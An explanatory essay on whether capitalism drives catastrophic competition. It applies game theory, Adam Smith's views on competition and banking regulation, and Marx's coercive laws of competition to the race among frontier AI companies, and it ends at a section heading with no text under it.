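# Does capitalism drive catastrophic competition? Smith, Marx and the race to build advanced AI

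## What the claim says and the ideas behind it

People who claim that capitalism drives catastrophic competition argue that firms must keep up with their rivals or go under, so they neglect safety and push costs onto other people, and that with a dangerous enough technology this ends in disaster. The argument predates computing. Its defenders draw on Karl Marx, who held that competition compels firms to accumulate capital, and its critics often draw on Adam Smith, who held that competition serves the public when it works within rules. The most disputed case today is artificial intelligence. Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose models, and a handful of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

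People inside these companies describe the pressure themselves. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Each company and each country, they wrote, is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In September Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that industry insiders thought the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. Nobody needs to blame capitalism to agree with either remark, which is a reason to take the claim apart. It contains four propositions:

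1. Competition makes firms spend less on safety than they would choose if they could decide together.
2. With some technologies the result is catastrophic and not merely bad.
3. The cause is capitalism and not rivalry in general.
4. Reform within capitalism cannot remove the pressure.

Any of these can be true while others are false. Rival restaurants might all skimp on kitchen hygiene without endangering civilisation. Capitalism might cause a harm that a well-drafted law could fix. And if the cause is rivalry in general rather than capitalism, reform may still fail for reasons unrelated to who owns the firms.

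The claim finds most support on the socialist left, but writers there do not all accept the same parts of it. Nick Couldry, in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), takes the danger to human survival seriously. He blames it on the development of powerful computing almost exclusively for economic ends, which he says include national economic competition as well as corporate profit. Wittekindt, in *Is AI going to kill us all?* (2026), also condemns capitalism, writing for the Revolutionary Communist International, which wants to replace the system rather than regulate it. But he rejects the prediction of an AI catastrophe, calling runaway self-improvement by AI impossible with today's technology.

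Reformers accept that commercial racing harms safety but think the harm can be repaired. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make serious risks more acute. He proposes slower development and a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace, but agrees with him about the commercial race and stresses that regulation shapes what markets reward. People who blame rivalry of any kind usually accept that competitors underspend on safety and that this risks catastrophe, but they object to singling out capitalism. People who think markets reward safety deny that competitors underspend on it, arguing that customers avoid dangerous products and accidents bring lawsuits. *How Could AI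 Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position, treating the competitive pressure as real under some conditions, which liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can alter.

### The terms

Capitalism here means an economy in which private owners hold most productive assets, most people work for wages, and competing firms produce for profit. A country with strict safety law and heavy fines is still capitalist if it meets this definition, so evidence that law has made an industry safe counts against the claim that reform cannot work.

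Competition is a broader idea than capitalism. Rivals compete when they seek something that not all of them can have, such as customers, investors' money, skilled staff or military advantage. This happens a great deal in capitalist economies, but also in football leagues and arms races. The dispute over whether capitalism is the cause is therefore about what private ownership and the profit motive add to rivalry that would exist anyway.

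Races between firms also differ from races between governments. Firms race for profit under a government that can fine them and courts that can hold them to a contract, while no comparable authority stands above governments, which race for security as well as wealth. Many writers treat the two kinds of race together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, groups AI developers and "state-like actors" under "competitive dynamics", which is reasonable in a catalogue of risks but obscures the difference that matters here. The two races also intensify each other when a government declines to restrain its own firms because it fears another country's.

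An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that the price of the activity does not reflect. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians, who, unlike the car's buyer, have not dealt with the manufacturer. Externalities do not depend on competition, since a monopolist also has too little reason to protect pedestrians. The complaint that firms push costs onto others is therefore separate from the complaint that they race each other, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

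In a race to the bottom, rivals keep lowering a standard because each fears losing to those who lower it first. Askell and colleagues describe a version in which one company moves money from safety testing to faster development. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their own testing to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worthwhile. This reasoning depends on a first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in market share or capability that goes to whoever releases a technology first. The weaker that advantage is, the less reason companies have to hurry, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may be weak in AI because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

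Such a race is one kind of collective action problem, a situation in which each party's best choice, given what the others do, leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. The parties here are the firms, and what is bad for them may be good for everyone else. A price war, for example, is a collective action problem for sellers but helps their customers, which is why antitrust law forbids sellers to solve it by fixing prices. Competition over safety harms the public when firms' neglect hurts people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Even then, firms deciding together may choose less safety than the public would, because their joint decision still doesn't take those people into account.

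### Two games

A numerical example shows how firms that all want safety can fail to provide it. Two firms, A and B, are developing similar systems, and each chooses to be careful or to go fast without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a firm, counting profit, reputation and its own exposure to an accident. Firm A's number comes first.

| | Firm B careful | Firm B fast |
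|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. A does better by going fast in both cases, so it goes fast. B reasons the same way, so each firm gets 1, when both could have had 3 by being careful.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the Rand Corporation around 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of a player's four payoffs, from best to worst: defecting alone, joint cooperation, joint defection, and cooperating alone. A's trust in B doesn't affect which choice is better for A. If A believes that B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful brings A an average of 3*p*. Going fast brings 4*p* +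 (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is better by exactly 1 for any value of *p*.

Now suppose the payoff to a firm that goes fast alone falls from 4 to 2, and everything else stays the same. A fine, lawsuits, or customers leaving a reckless supplier might cause this.

| | Firm B careful | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to go fast, A should still go fast, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. But if A expects B to be careful, A now does better by being careful too, because 3 is better than 2. The game has two stable outcomes, both careful and both fast, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. With these payoffs, a firm does better by being careful if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful. If *p* is the probability that the other firm is careful, the expected payoff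 is 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from going fast, and the first is larger when *p* is above one half.

Philosophers call this game the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together. Economists know the same pair of games from *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen 1967), which is about how much a society should save. Sen called the many-player prisoner's dilemma the isolation paradox and the more hopeful game the assurance problem. In Sen's assurance problem, as *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond 2008) sets it out, cooperating is a player's best choice only if every other player cooperates. That condition is hard to meet in an industry with many firms. A firm that is 90 per cent sure that each of six rivals, taken separately, will cooperate is only about 53 per cent sure that all six will. With a seventh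 rival, the figure falls to 48 per cent, below the one-half that the numbers above require.

Journalists tend to assume that AI companies face the harsher game, the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes this diagnosis because any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. But a firm that is careful alone gets 0 in both tables, so that risk is present in both games. The games differ in whether a firm would still go fast if it knew that all its rivals were being careful. The employees' statement doesn't address this, although one signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge is useful in the trust game but nearly useless in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

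Danger can change the game, because a firm that expects to suffer in a disaster gains less from going fast. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a disaster risk that is high relative to profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, as in the trust game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) contains a similar result, in which two firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown at low hazard, but both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate hazard. If the firms disagree about the hazard, one unworried firm is enough to make both go fast. If A thinks the risk is slight and faces the payoffs of the first table, A will go fast whatever B does. Even if B has the payoffs of the second table and wants to be careful, B can predict what A will do and will go fast too.

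### Enforcement or assurance

The two games call for different reforms. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful is worth little because each firm gains by breaking it even when the other keeps its word, so somebody has to impose a penalty. With the numbers above, if any firm that goes fast is sure to be fined more than 1, being careful is the better choice whatever its rival does. In the trust game, firms need no penalty once they believe each other, so inspections, published test results or a credible public commitment may be enough. A law can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into the trust game by lowering what a firm gains from going fast alone. These measures could then provide the trust that firms need.

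Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, more to gain from cooperating together, less to lose from cooperating alone, less to gain from exploiting a careful rival, and more to lose if everyone defects. Lowering the payoff for exploiting a careful rival from 4 to 2 is an example of the fourth. Reducing the loss to a firm that is careful alone also helps. If that firm receives 0.5 instead of 0 in the trust game, each firm needs to be only one-third confident that the other will be careful, rather than one-half.

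Repeated play offers another way out, even from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each firm stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast forever. A firm that goes fast first gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of the 3 per round it would have got by staying careful. With these payoffs, staying careful does at least as well as cheating if the chance of another round is at least one in three. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think one-round examples make the problem look worse than it is. They add that if AI progress is very rapid, development may resemble a single round, with no time left to punish a firm that cheats.

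### What makes a harm catastrophic

In this argument, a harm is catastrophic when it is large, irreversible, and costs more than the responsible firm could pay. Ordinary product failures can be terrible without meeting this test. If a car is defective, for example, the manufacturer can recall it and compensate the injured, and regulators can tighten the rules before the next model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers risks that might meet the test, including AI assistance with biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems.

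Each condition weakens a safeguard that works elsewhere. When harm is irreversible, customers and regulators who wait to see how a product fails may find out too late to act. Such harm can also remove the later rounds that retaliation depends on. One expert in the 272-person study expected developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, for fear of a public and regulatory backlash. That fear restrains a company only to the extent that the company expects people to be able to respond after the accident.

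Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that it could not pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. A purely profit-seeking board would therefore refuse to spend $3 billion on removing the risk, though society would gain more than three times the cost. A monopolist would make the same decision, and so might a state enterprise whose managers answered only for its budget. Competition makes matters worse because time spent removing the risk can also put the company behind its rivals.

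Human extinction would be unusual even among catastrophes because it would kill the firm's owners along with everyone else. The firm would therefore bear part of the harm itself, which ought to favour caution but may not be enough to stop it racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that when enough firms are competing, they keep racing even if achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize and is still exposed to whatever its rivals build.

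## Adam Smith: competition works within rules

Adam Smith (1723–1790), a Scottish moral philosopher, published *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* in 1776. The word capitalism was not yet in use, and Smith wrote about "commercial society", in which nearly everyone lives by exchange. He thought competition in such a society usually served the public, and he explained how in enough detail that readers can tell when it would not.

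### From self-interest to low prices

Early in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith observes that the butcher, the brewer and the baker supply our dinner out of self-interest, not kindness. But self-interest alone does not protect customers, since a baker without rivals could charge whatever hungry people would pay. Competition protects them, and Smith analyses it in the chapter *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*.

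Smith defines a good's natural price as the price that just covers the rent, wages and profit needed to bring it to market, each at the ordinary local rate. Its market price is what it sells for. Suppose the natural price of a pair of shoes is 10 shillings. If shoemakers bring too few pairs to market, buyers bid against each other and the price rises to perhaps 14 shillings. Shoemaking now pays better than other trades, so people move capital and labour into it until supply catches up and the price falls back. If shoemakers bring too many pairs, they undercut each other to clear their stock, the price drops below 10 shillings, and some of them leave the trade. Smith describes prices as "continually gravitating" towards the natural price.

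This process works even if nobody wants shoes to be cheap. A shoemaker who held out for 12 shillings would lose customers to one who accepted 10. Smith writes that competition "obliges" dealers to accept the natural price, and Karl Marx later built a much darker account on this compulsion. A monopolist escapes the compulsion by undersupplying the market and charging the most that buyers will pay. Under free competition, the price is the lowest that sellers can accept for long and stay in business.

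The mechanism depends on what Smith calls "perfect liberty", meaning that people can change trades as often as they please. He lists several obstacles. Merchants conceal unusually high profits so that rivals won't compete for them, and a dyer who finds a cheaper way to make a colour may keep the secret for life. Laws can also keep rivals out by granting monopolies or limiting who may enter a trade.

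### The invisible hand

The phrase "invisible hand" occurs only once in *The Wealth of Nations*, according to the essay on its fourth part in Liberty Fund's *Compounding Interest*, a collection for the book's 250th anniversary in 2026. It appears in a chapter against import restrictions. British producers of woollens, silk and other goods had obtained duties or bans on foreign competitors. Smith argues that such measures cannot increase a country's industry beyond what its capital can support, and that they only divert capital from one use to another, probably a worse one.

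He then argues that owners of capital need no such direction. If profits are about equal, a merchant prefers to trade at home, where he can watch his capital and knows the law and the people he deals with. The merchant also looks for the use of his capital that yields the most valuable product, because that brings him the most profit. Each merchant therefore tends to increase the nation's income while seeking only his own security and gain. Smith writes that "an invisible hand" leads the merchant, here and in many other cases, to serve an end he did not intend.

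Smith's argument is complete without the phrase "invisible hand", which was not a technical term for him. He had also applied it to rich landlords whose spending feeds the poor, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), and to the god Jupiter, in an essay on astronomy. He claimed only that self-interest "frequently" serves the public, and both of his reasons can fail. An investor who can supervise a foreign business as easily as a domestic one has less reason to stay at home, and the most valuable product may harm people whose losses don't affect its price. The passage is a serious objection to ministers who want to choose industries for the country, but it gives little help in deciding whether a profitable product is safe.

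### Natural liberty and its limits

Smith favoured what he called "the obvious and simple system of natural liberty", in which people may pursue their own interest in their own way as long as they do not violate "the laws of justice". The government stops directing private industry, a task for which Smith thought no human wisdom was sufficient. AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations* lists the government's remaining duties as national defence, the administration of justice, and some public works and institutions.

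The proviso about justice is substantial. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, justice mainly means not harming others, and Smith illustrates it with a race. A runner may strain every muscle to beat his competitors, but if he jostles one or throws him down, the spectators turn against him because this is "a violation of fair play". Smith also considers bystanders, arguing in the same book that a man who throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without warning anyone deserves some punishment even if it hits nobody. He was therefore willing to punish people for endangering strangers, though he thought severe punishment unjust when no harm followed.

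### Merchants and other people's money

Smith had confidence in competition but distrusted the people who competed. People of the same trade seldom meet, he wrote, without the conversation ending in "a conspiracy against the publick, or in some contrivance to raise prices". Duncan and Nolan (2024), in *Adam Smith and the Bankers*, highlight the less familiar lines that follow. Smith thought no law could prevent such meetings without violating liberty, but that the law should do nothing to encourage them. He objected even to a public register of a town's tradesmen, because it would help them find one another. Anyone who proposes letting firms collude for the sake of safety has to address this warning.

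At the end of the first part of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith gives a more general reason to distrust dealers. Rents and wages tend to rise as a country grows richer, so landlords and workers share the public's interest in prosperity. The rate of profit tends to fall, because more capital is competing for the same business. Dealers therefore always want "to widen the market and to narrow the competition". Smith thought a wider market was often good for the public too, but narrower competition never was, because it let dealers charge more than the natural price. He advised legislators to examine any commercial law that dealers proposed with "the most suspicious attention".

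Legislators might not feel free to do so. Later in the chapter on imports, Smith compares manufacturers enriched by monopoly to "an overgrown standing army" that could intimidate Parliament. Members who supported them gained a reputation for understanding trade, while those who opposed them could expect abuse and sometimes physical danger, whatever their rank or record of public service.

Joint-stock companies, the ancestors of the modern corporation, worried Smith for a different reason. He writes in *Book V* that their directors manage "other people's money" and cannot be expected to watch it as carefully as partners in a private firm watch their own. Most shareholders don't try to understand the business and are content with their dividend. They also risk only their shares, whereas private partners could lose everything they owned.

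Smith thought such companies could succeed without a monopoly only in trades that could be reduced to routine. Duncan and Nolan report that he named banking, insurance, canals and city water supply. His prediction has held up poorly, since companies with many shareholders now dominate large-scale industry, including work that isn't routine. His main complaint was also that directors waste their shareholders' money, which is different from endangering strangers. The point about limited losses is more relevant to catastrophes, which cost more than a firm can pay.

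### The Ayr Bank

Smith's fullest account of competition going wrong concerns Scottish banking. Banks in Scotland issued their own notes, which were promises to pay the bearer in gold or silver on demand. A bank earned interest by lending its notes, so it had a reason to issue more. But people brought back any notes they had no use for, and the bank then had to find the gold or silver to pay them, often at considerable expense. In Book II, Smith compares a well-run bank to a pond that stays full because one stream runs in as fast as another runs out.

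Some Scottish traders found a way to borrow more than the banks wanted to lend them. A trader in Edinburgh would write a bill requiring an associate in London, who owed him nothing, to pay a sum in two months. A bank gave the trader cash for the bill straight away. Before payment fell due, the associate raised the money by writing a slightly larger bill for the trader to pay, and the two kept doing this, sometimes for years. Interest was 5 per cent a year, and each new bill cost at least half a per cent in commission. With more than six bills a year, the money cost over 8 per cent a year.

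The banks were slow to see that they were financing entire ventures in this way. Once they did, they could not stop suddenly without bankrupting the borrowers and perhaps themselves. They kept lending for a time while making credit steadily harder to get.

The Ayr Bank, formally Douglas, Heron and Company, opened in 1769 to relieve what its founders saw as a shortage of credit. Smith tells its story without naming it. The bank lent against almost any bill, financed slow projects such as land improvement, and lent many of its shareholders the money they owed for their shares. It grew very fast, and Duncan and Nolan report that by the time it collapsed, it held 40 per cent of the assets of Scottish banks and had issued a quarter of their notes.

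Its notes came back faster than it could find gold to redeem them, so it borrowed in London by the same costly method as its customers. According to Smith, when it stopped paying it had about £200,000 of notes in circulation and more than £600,000 of London bills outstanding. It paid over 8 per cent for the borrowed money and lent it at 5, so on Smith's figures it was losing more than £18,000 a year on that money and earning at most £10,000 on the notes.

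In June 1772 a London bank closely connected to the Ayr Bank failed, and on 25 June the Ayr Bank itself suspended payments. Only four of Edinburgh's private banks survived, out of perhaps more than twenty. Smith's friend the philosopher David Hume wrote to him of "universal Loss of Credit" and reported that the Carron ironworks, which employed nearly 10,000 people, was reeling. Hume asked whether these events had changed Smith's theory. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff, whose work Duncan and Nolan discuss, thinks they did, because Smith's early drafts praise paper money without the later warnings about its fragility.

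This was only partly a race to the bottom. The Ayr Bank lowered its standards to win business, but the established Edinburgh banks became more cautious and were glad to lose their worst borrowers. Smith remarks that the new bank ended up rescuing the rivals its founders had hoped to replace. Competition punished the reckless bank, as his theory predicts, but too late to prevent a crisis that also hurt people who had never dealt with the bank.

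The bank's partners were liable for its debts with everything they owned, so its creditors were eventually repaid in full. By August 1775 only 112 of the 226 partners were still solvent. The threat of personal ruin had not prevented the bank's losses, perhaps because the partners did not understand the risk or left it to the directors to worry about.

### Party walls

Smith wanted the law to impose a few rules on banks. Parliament had already banned Scottish notes under £1 in 1765, and he proposed raising the minimum to £5. Very small notes, which in Yorkshire went down to sixpence, let people become bankers even if nobody would have accepted their promise to pay £5. When these "beggarly bankers" failed, poor people who had taken their notes as payment bore the losses. With a higher minimum, paper money would circulate mainly among dealers, who were better able to judge the issuer.

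He also supported Parliament's ban on the optional clause, which let a bank postpone payment for six months if it added interest. While the clause was in use, uncertainty about payment could make money in Dumfries worth 4 per cent less than money in Carlisle, less than thirty miles away. People in Dumfries paid in Scottish notes, while people in Carlisle paid in gold.

Smith also defended the legal limit on interest, which stood at 5 per cent throughout his life. If the law allowed 8 or 10 per cent, he thought, most loans would go to "prodigals and projectors", because only spendthrifts and promoters of wild schemes would promise to pay so much. Duncan and Nolan restate this as a problem of hidden information. A lender who cannot tell careful borrowers from reckless ones may drive the careful ones away by charging a high rate. A limit prevents loans at rates that only reckless people would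 accept, though some of them will still get loans at the lower rate. Smith's support for the limit is hard to reconcile with the invisible hand. In the chapter on imports, he says that individuals judge better than any lawgiver where to put their capital, but here he expects lenders seeking high returns to waste it.

Smith defends the rule on small notes by comparing it to the laws that already obliged builders to put up party walls, which stop a fire spreading from one house to the next. He concedes that stopping a banker from issuing a sixpenny note that his neighbours are willing to take violates the natural liberty which law ought to protect. The party wall laws, he says, violate it in exactly the same way. But he argues that all governments, the freest as well as the most despotic, do and should restrain a few people from using their liberty in ways that "might endanger the security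 of the whole society".

On this argument, the law may restrain a trade even when buyer and seller both consent, because the danger extends to people who have not agreed to it. The law may also act before anyone is hurt, since a party wall is useless unless it is already standing when a fire starts. The restraint is narrow, because a law on party walls leaves owners free to decide what kind of house to build and whom to sell it to.

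### How far the principle reaches

Scholars disagree about how much regulation this argument supports. In an anniversary essay published by Econlib, Maria Pia Paganelli credits sound banking mainly to competition. She argues that banks that issue too many notes soon have to redeem them at a loss, so bankers learn to be prudent, and that past failures were mostly due to inexperience. She treats the rules Smith compares to party walls as exceptions for a couple of practices competition would not correct.

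The end of the banking chapter supports her. Smith says that if the law forbids small notes and requires payment on demand, banking can be "in all other respects perfectly free". He welcomes the growing number of banks because each has to hold enough cash to survive a run started by its rivals, and because the failure of any one matters less when there are many.

Some economists would drop even these restrictions. Lawrence White and George Selgin belong to a school that credits Scotland's financial stability to the freedom of its banks. Members of the school argue that Smith exaggerated the trouble with small notes. They also regret the loss of the optional clause, which could help a sound bank survive a run when it was temporarily short of gold.

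Duncan and Nolan read the chapter differently, counting ten rules that Smith endorsed. Five were standards for bankers to adopt themselves, such as lending only for short periods. The other five needed the force of law: a limit on interest, unlimited liability for owners, free entry into banking, payment on demand, and a minimum size for notes. They think these rules were meant chiefly to protect the monetary system rather than any single bank, an aim regulators now call macroprudential. They read the party wall as an image of contagion, in which one bank's failure destroys confidence in others. They also quote the economist George Stigler, who thought natural liberty was "little more than a working rule" that Smith often set aside.

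Smith's text does not fit the view that experience would cure imprudence. He complained that banks, including the experienced Bank of England, had "not always understood or attended to" their own interest. Paganelli's mechanism also depends on payment on demand, which Smith wanted the law to enforce. But Duncan and Nolan's reading has limits too, as they partly acknowledge. The Ayr Bank failed seven years after Parliament had restricted small notes and banned the optional clause. Its main fault was reckless lending, and Smith left lending decisions to bankers' judgement and never proposed a regulator to supervise them. He stated a broad principle but applied it sparingly. Someone who wants to regulate a new danger can fairly cite that principle, but would still have to show that the danger spreads and that competition will not contain it.

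### Harm beyond buyer and seller

Smith's account of prices explains why competition may fail to contain such a danger, although he did not draw this conclusion himself. Suppose that making the 10-shilling pair of shoes pollutes a river and does 3 shillings of damage to people downstream, and that preventing the pollution would cost 1 shilling. A shoemaker who prevents it has to charge 11 shillings and loses customers to rivals who still charge 10, so the same competition that stops him from overcharging also discourages him from preventing the pollution. If a law requires every shoemaker to prevent it, the natural price rises to 11 shillings, competition holds it there, and the careful shoemaker no longer loses business to careless ones. A law requiring party walls has the same effect, because no builder can undercut another by leaving out the wall.

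His argument for having many banks is harder to extend. Dividing a trade among many small firms makes the public safer if each firm can do only a little damage. But if even a small firm could cause a catastrophe, more firms mean more chances of one. If each of ten firms has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent.

A party-wall law also needs an authority over both houses, and no such authority exists between countries. Smith knew that countries injured one another. The Liberty Fund essay on Book IV collects his attacks on the cruelty of colonial conquest and on the doctrine that nations grow rich by "beggaring all their neighbours". But he lacked a remedy. He suggested that independent nations would respect one another's rights only when they were strong enough to inspire "mutual fear", and he hoped commerce would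 spread that strength more evenly. He also put defence ahead of wealth, so he approved of the Navigation Acts, which restricted foreign shipping. A government that considered a dangerous technology vital to its defence could find some support in Smith for refusing to restrain it.

Smith also doesn't explain how a legislature can control firms that are able to frighten it. He thought free trade would never be fully restored in Britain, partly because the private interests of many individuals "irresistibly oppose it". The rule on small notes illustrates this problem. The two large Edinburgh banks wanted their smaller competitors' notes suppressed, arguing that this would make money more stable. Duncan and Nolan suspect that their motives were mixed. So the measure Smith compared to a party wall was also a request from established dealers for less competition, the kind of request he had told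 legislators to distrust. The banks' motives don't prove the measure wrong, since a self-interested proposal can still prevent harm. But a legislature has to judge the danger for itself, and Smith's account of Parliament gives little reason to expect that it will.

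## Karl Marx: competition compels firms to accumulate

Adam Smith's shoemaker accepts the natural price because his rivals would otherwise take his customers. Karl Marx (1818–1883), a German philosopher and revolutionary who lived in exile in London, agreed that competition constrains owners in this way but thought it compelled them to do much more. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he argued that it forces them to keep enlarging their businesses and, unless somebody stops them, to wear out their workers. He called these pressures the coercive laws of competition.

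### Money that has to grow

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx explains capital by comparing two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn and uses the proceeds to buy clothes to wear, which Marx writes as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110, which Marx writes as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment. The merchant trades to gain the extra £10, since swapping £100 for £100 would be absurd. Capital is money advanced in this way to get more back. Marx calls the increment surplus value and argues that in industry it comes from workers who produce more value in a day than they are paid in wages.

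The peasant's need for clothes limits how much corn he has to sell. The merchant has no such limit, because £110 differs from £100 only in amount, so his reason for turning £100 into more applies equally to £110. Marx found the distinction in Aristotle, who contrasted running a household, which needs only so many useful things, with making money, which has no limit. Marx called the capitalist "a rational miser" because both want ever more money, but the miser hoards it while the capitalist keeps reinvesting it.

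This shows that the aim has no natural stopping point, but not that anyone has to pursue it. The merchant could retire on his £110. Marx would reply that he had then ceased to be a capitalist, which is true by Marx's definition but proves little about how merchants behave. In chapter 24, Marx says that competition compels capitalists to keep expanding their capital. He describes a spinner with £10,000 of capital who makes £2,000 of surplus value in a year. If the spinner puts the £2,000 back into cotton, machinery and wages, it brings in another £400, and the £400, if reinvested, brings in £80. Accumulation is Marx's term for turning surplus value into capital in this way.

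The spinner might prefer to spend the £2,000 on a country house. But as industry develops, a mill needs more and more capital to operate, and competition "compels him to keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it". The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel rests the argument entirely on competition, writing in *The Laws of Motion of the Capitalist Mode of Production* that without it "the fire of growth would burn out".

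### Twelve articles a day

Marx gives an example in chapter 12, where a shilling is twelve pence. An employer pays a worker 5 shillings for a 12-hour day, and the worker makes 12 articles. Each article uses up sixpence of materials and equipment and sells for a shilling. The employer receives 12 shillings, spends 6 on materials and equipment and 5 on wages, and keeps 1.

One employer then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. Materials still cost sixpence an article, but the day's labour is now spread over twice as many articles. Marx puts the new cost of each at ninepence, including its share of the usual shilling of daily surplus. To sell twice the output, the employer drops his price to tenpence, which undercuts everyone else and still leaves him an extra penny on each article.

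| | Articles | Price | Revenue | Materials | Wages | Daily surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms use the old method | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| The innovating firm | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| A rival that keeps the old method and matches the price | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | −1s |
| All firms use the new method | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

Marx doesn't work out the position of a rival who keeps the old method, but it follows from his figures. If the rival matches the price of tenpence, he loses a shilling a day. If he keeps charging a shilling an article, he loses his customers. So he copies the new method, the others do too, and the price falls to ninepence, a quarter less than buyers paid at the start. Every firm, including the innovator, is back to a surplus of 1 shilling a day, and any of them can begin the process again by finding a still cheaper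 method.

This competitive pressure depends little on the owners' characters. The innovator may be greedy, or may simply enjoy improving machines. His rival may be a kind man who dislikes the new method because it is hard on his workers, but he loses the same shilling a day as an unkind man would, and he can hold out on principle only as long as his savings last. Marx describes the capitalist as one wheel in a "social mechanism".

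Marx's example shows that firms must adopt cheaper methods, but people who borrow it sometimes miss that a cheaper method need not be harmful. Doubling output in the example hurts only the slower firms. It supports an argument about safety only if the careless method is also cheaper and someone other than the firm suffers for it. In that case, an owner with a surplus of 1 shilling a day who spends a shilling a day on safety guards for his machinery makes nothing, and has nothing to invest when the next improvement arrives. But Marx's firms sell identical goods and can copy one another freely, and a firm with a patent or loyal customers can better afford to be careful.

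### The working day

Marx describes the harm in chapter 10, on the length of the working day. An employer buys a day's labour, but the purchase doesn't settle how long the day is. Marx imagines a worker arguing for a limit. The worker says he could last 30 years with a reasonable amount of work, so an employer who uses him up in 10 is taking three days' worth of his strength for each day's pay. The employer answers that a buyer may make full use of what he has bought. Each is claiming an ordinary right of exchange, and Marx concludes that "between equal rights force decides".

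Marx argues that employers can ruin the workers they depend on because people keep arriving from the countryside to replace them. An employer who shortened the working day would bear the cost at once, while the benefit of a healthier population would come years later and go mostly to other firms. Marx compares the exhaustion of workers to that of English farmland, which farmers had depleted so badly that they had to fertilize it with imported guano.

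In his best-known lines on the subject, Marx writes that everyone in a stock swindle knows the crash will come, but each hopes it will fall on his neighbour after he has got his own money out. He says the motto of capitalists and the nations they dominate is "*Après moi le déluge!*", or "After me, the flood". He argues that capitalists disregard the worker's health and length of life "unless under compulsion from society", and that the prospect of humanity's eventual depopulation affects business no more than the chance of the earth falling into the sun. But he adds that none of this depends on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist", because free competition imposes it on each of them from outside.

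The passage combines two reasons for neglecting the future. The swindler expects to escape the crash, so he would behave the same way without any rivals. The employer in a competitive trade may gain nothing from the harm and may regret it, but he could not stay in business if he alone stopped. Only the employer is an example of coercive competition. The swindler pushes losses onto others, which a monopolist can also do.

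Marx also tries to show that producing for profit is at fault, rather than ownership or greed as such. Athenian gentlemen and Norman barons also lived off other people's labour, but he argues that when owners wanted goods to use, their wants were limited, so they demanded a limited amount of work. In the ancient world, he finds people being worked to death mainly in gold and silver mines, which produced money itself. He says slavery in the American South was milder while planters produced mostly for local use, but once cotton exports became vital, planters sometimes worked slaves to death in seven years.

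This comparison is the closest Marx comes to testing whether capitalism is the cause, because the South kept the same form of ownership while its market changed. But he gives no figures for the earlier period, so it is only suggestive. It also concerns slaves, and a slave economy is not capitalist if capitalism means that most people work for wages. If Marx is right, the danger comes from production for a competitive world market, with or without wage labour.

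### The potters and the weavers

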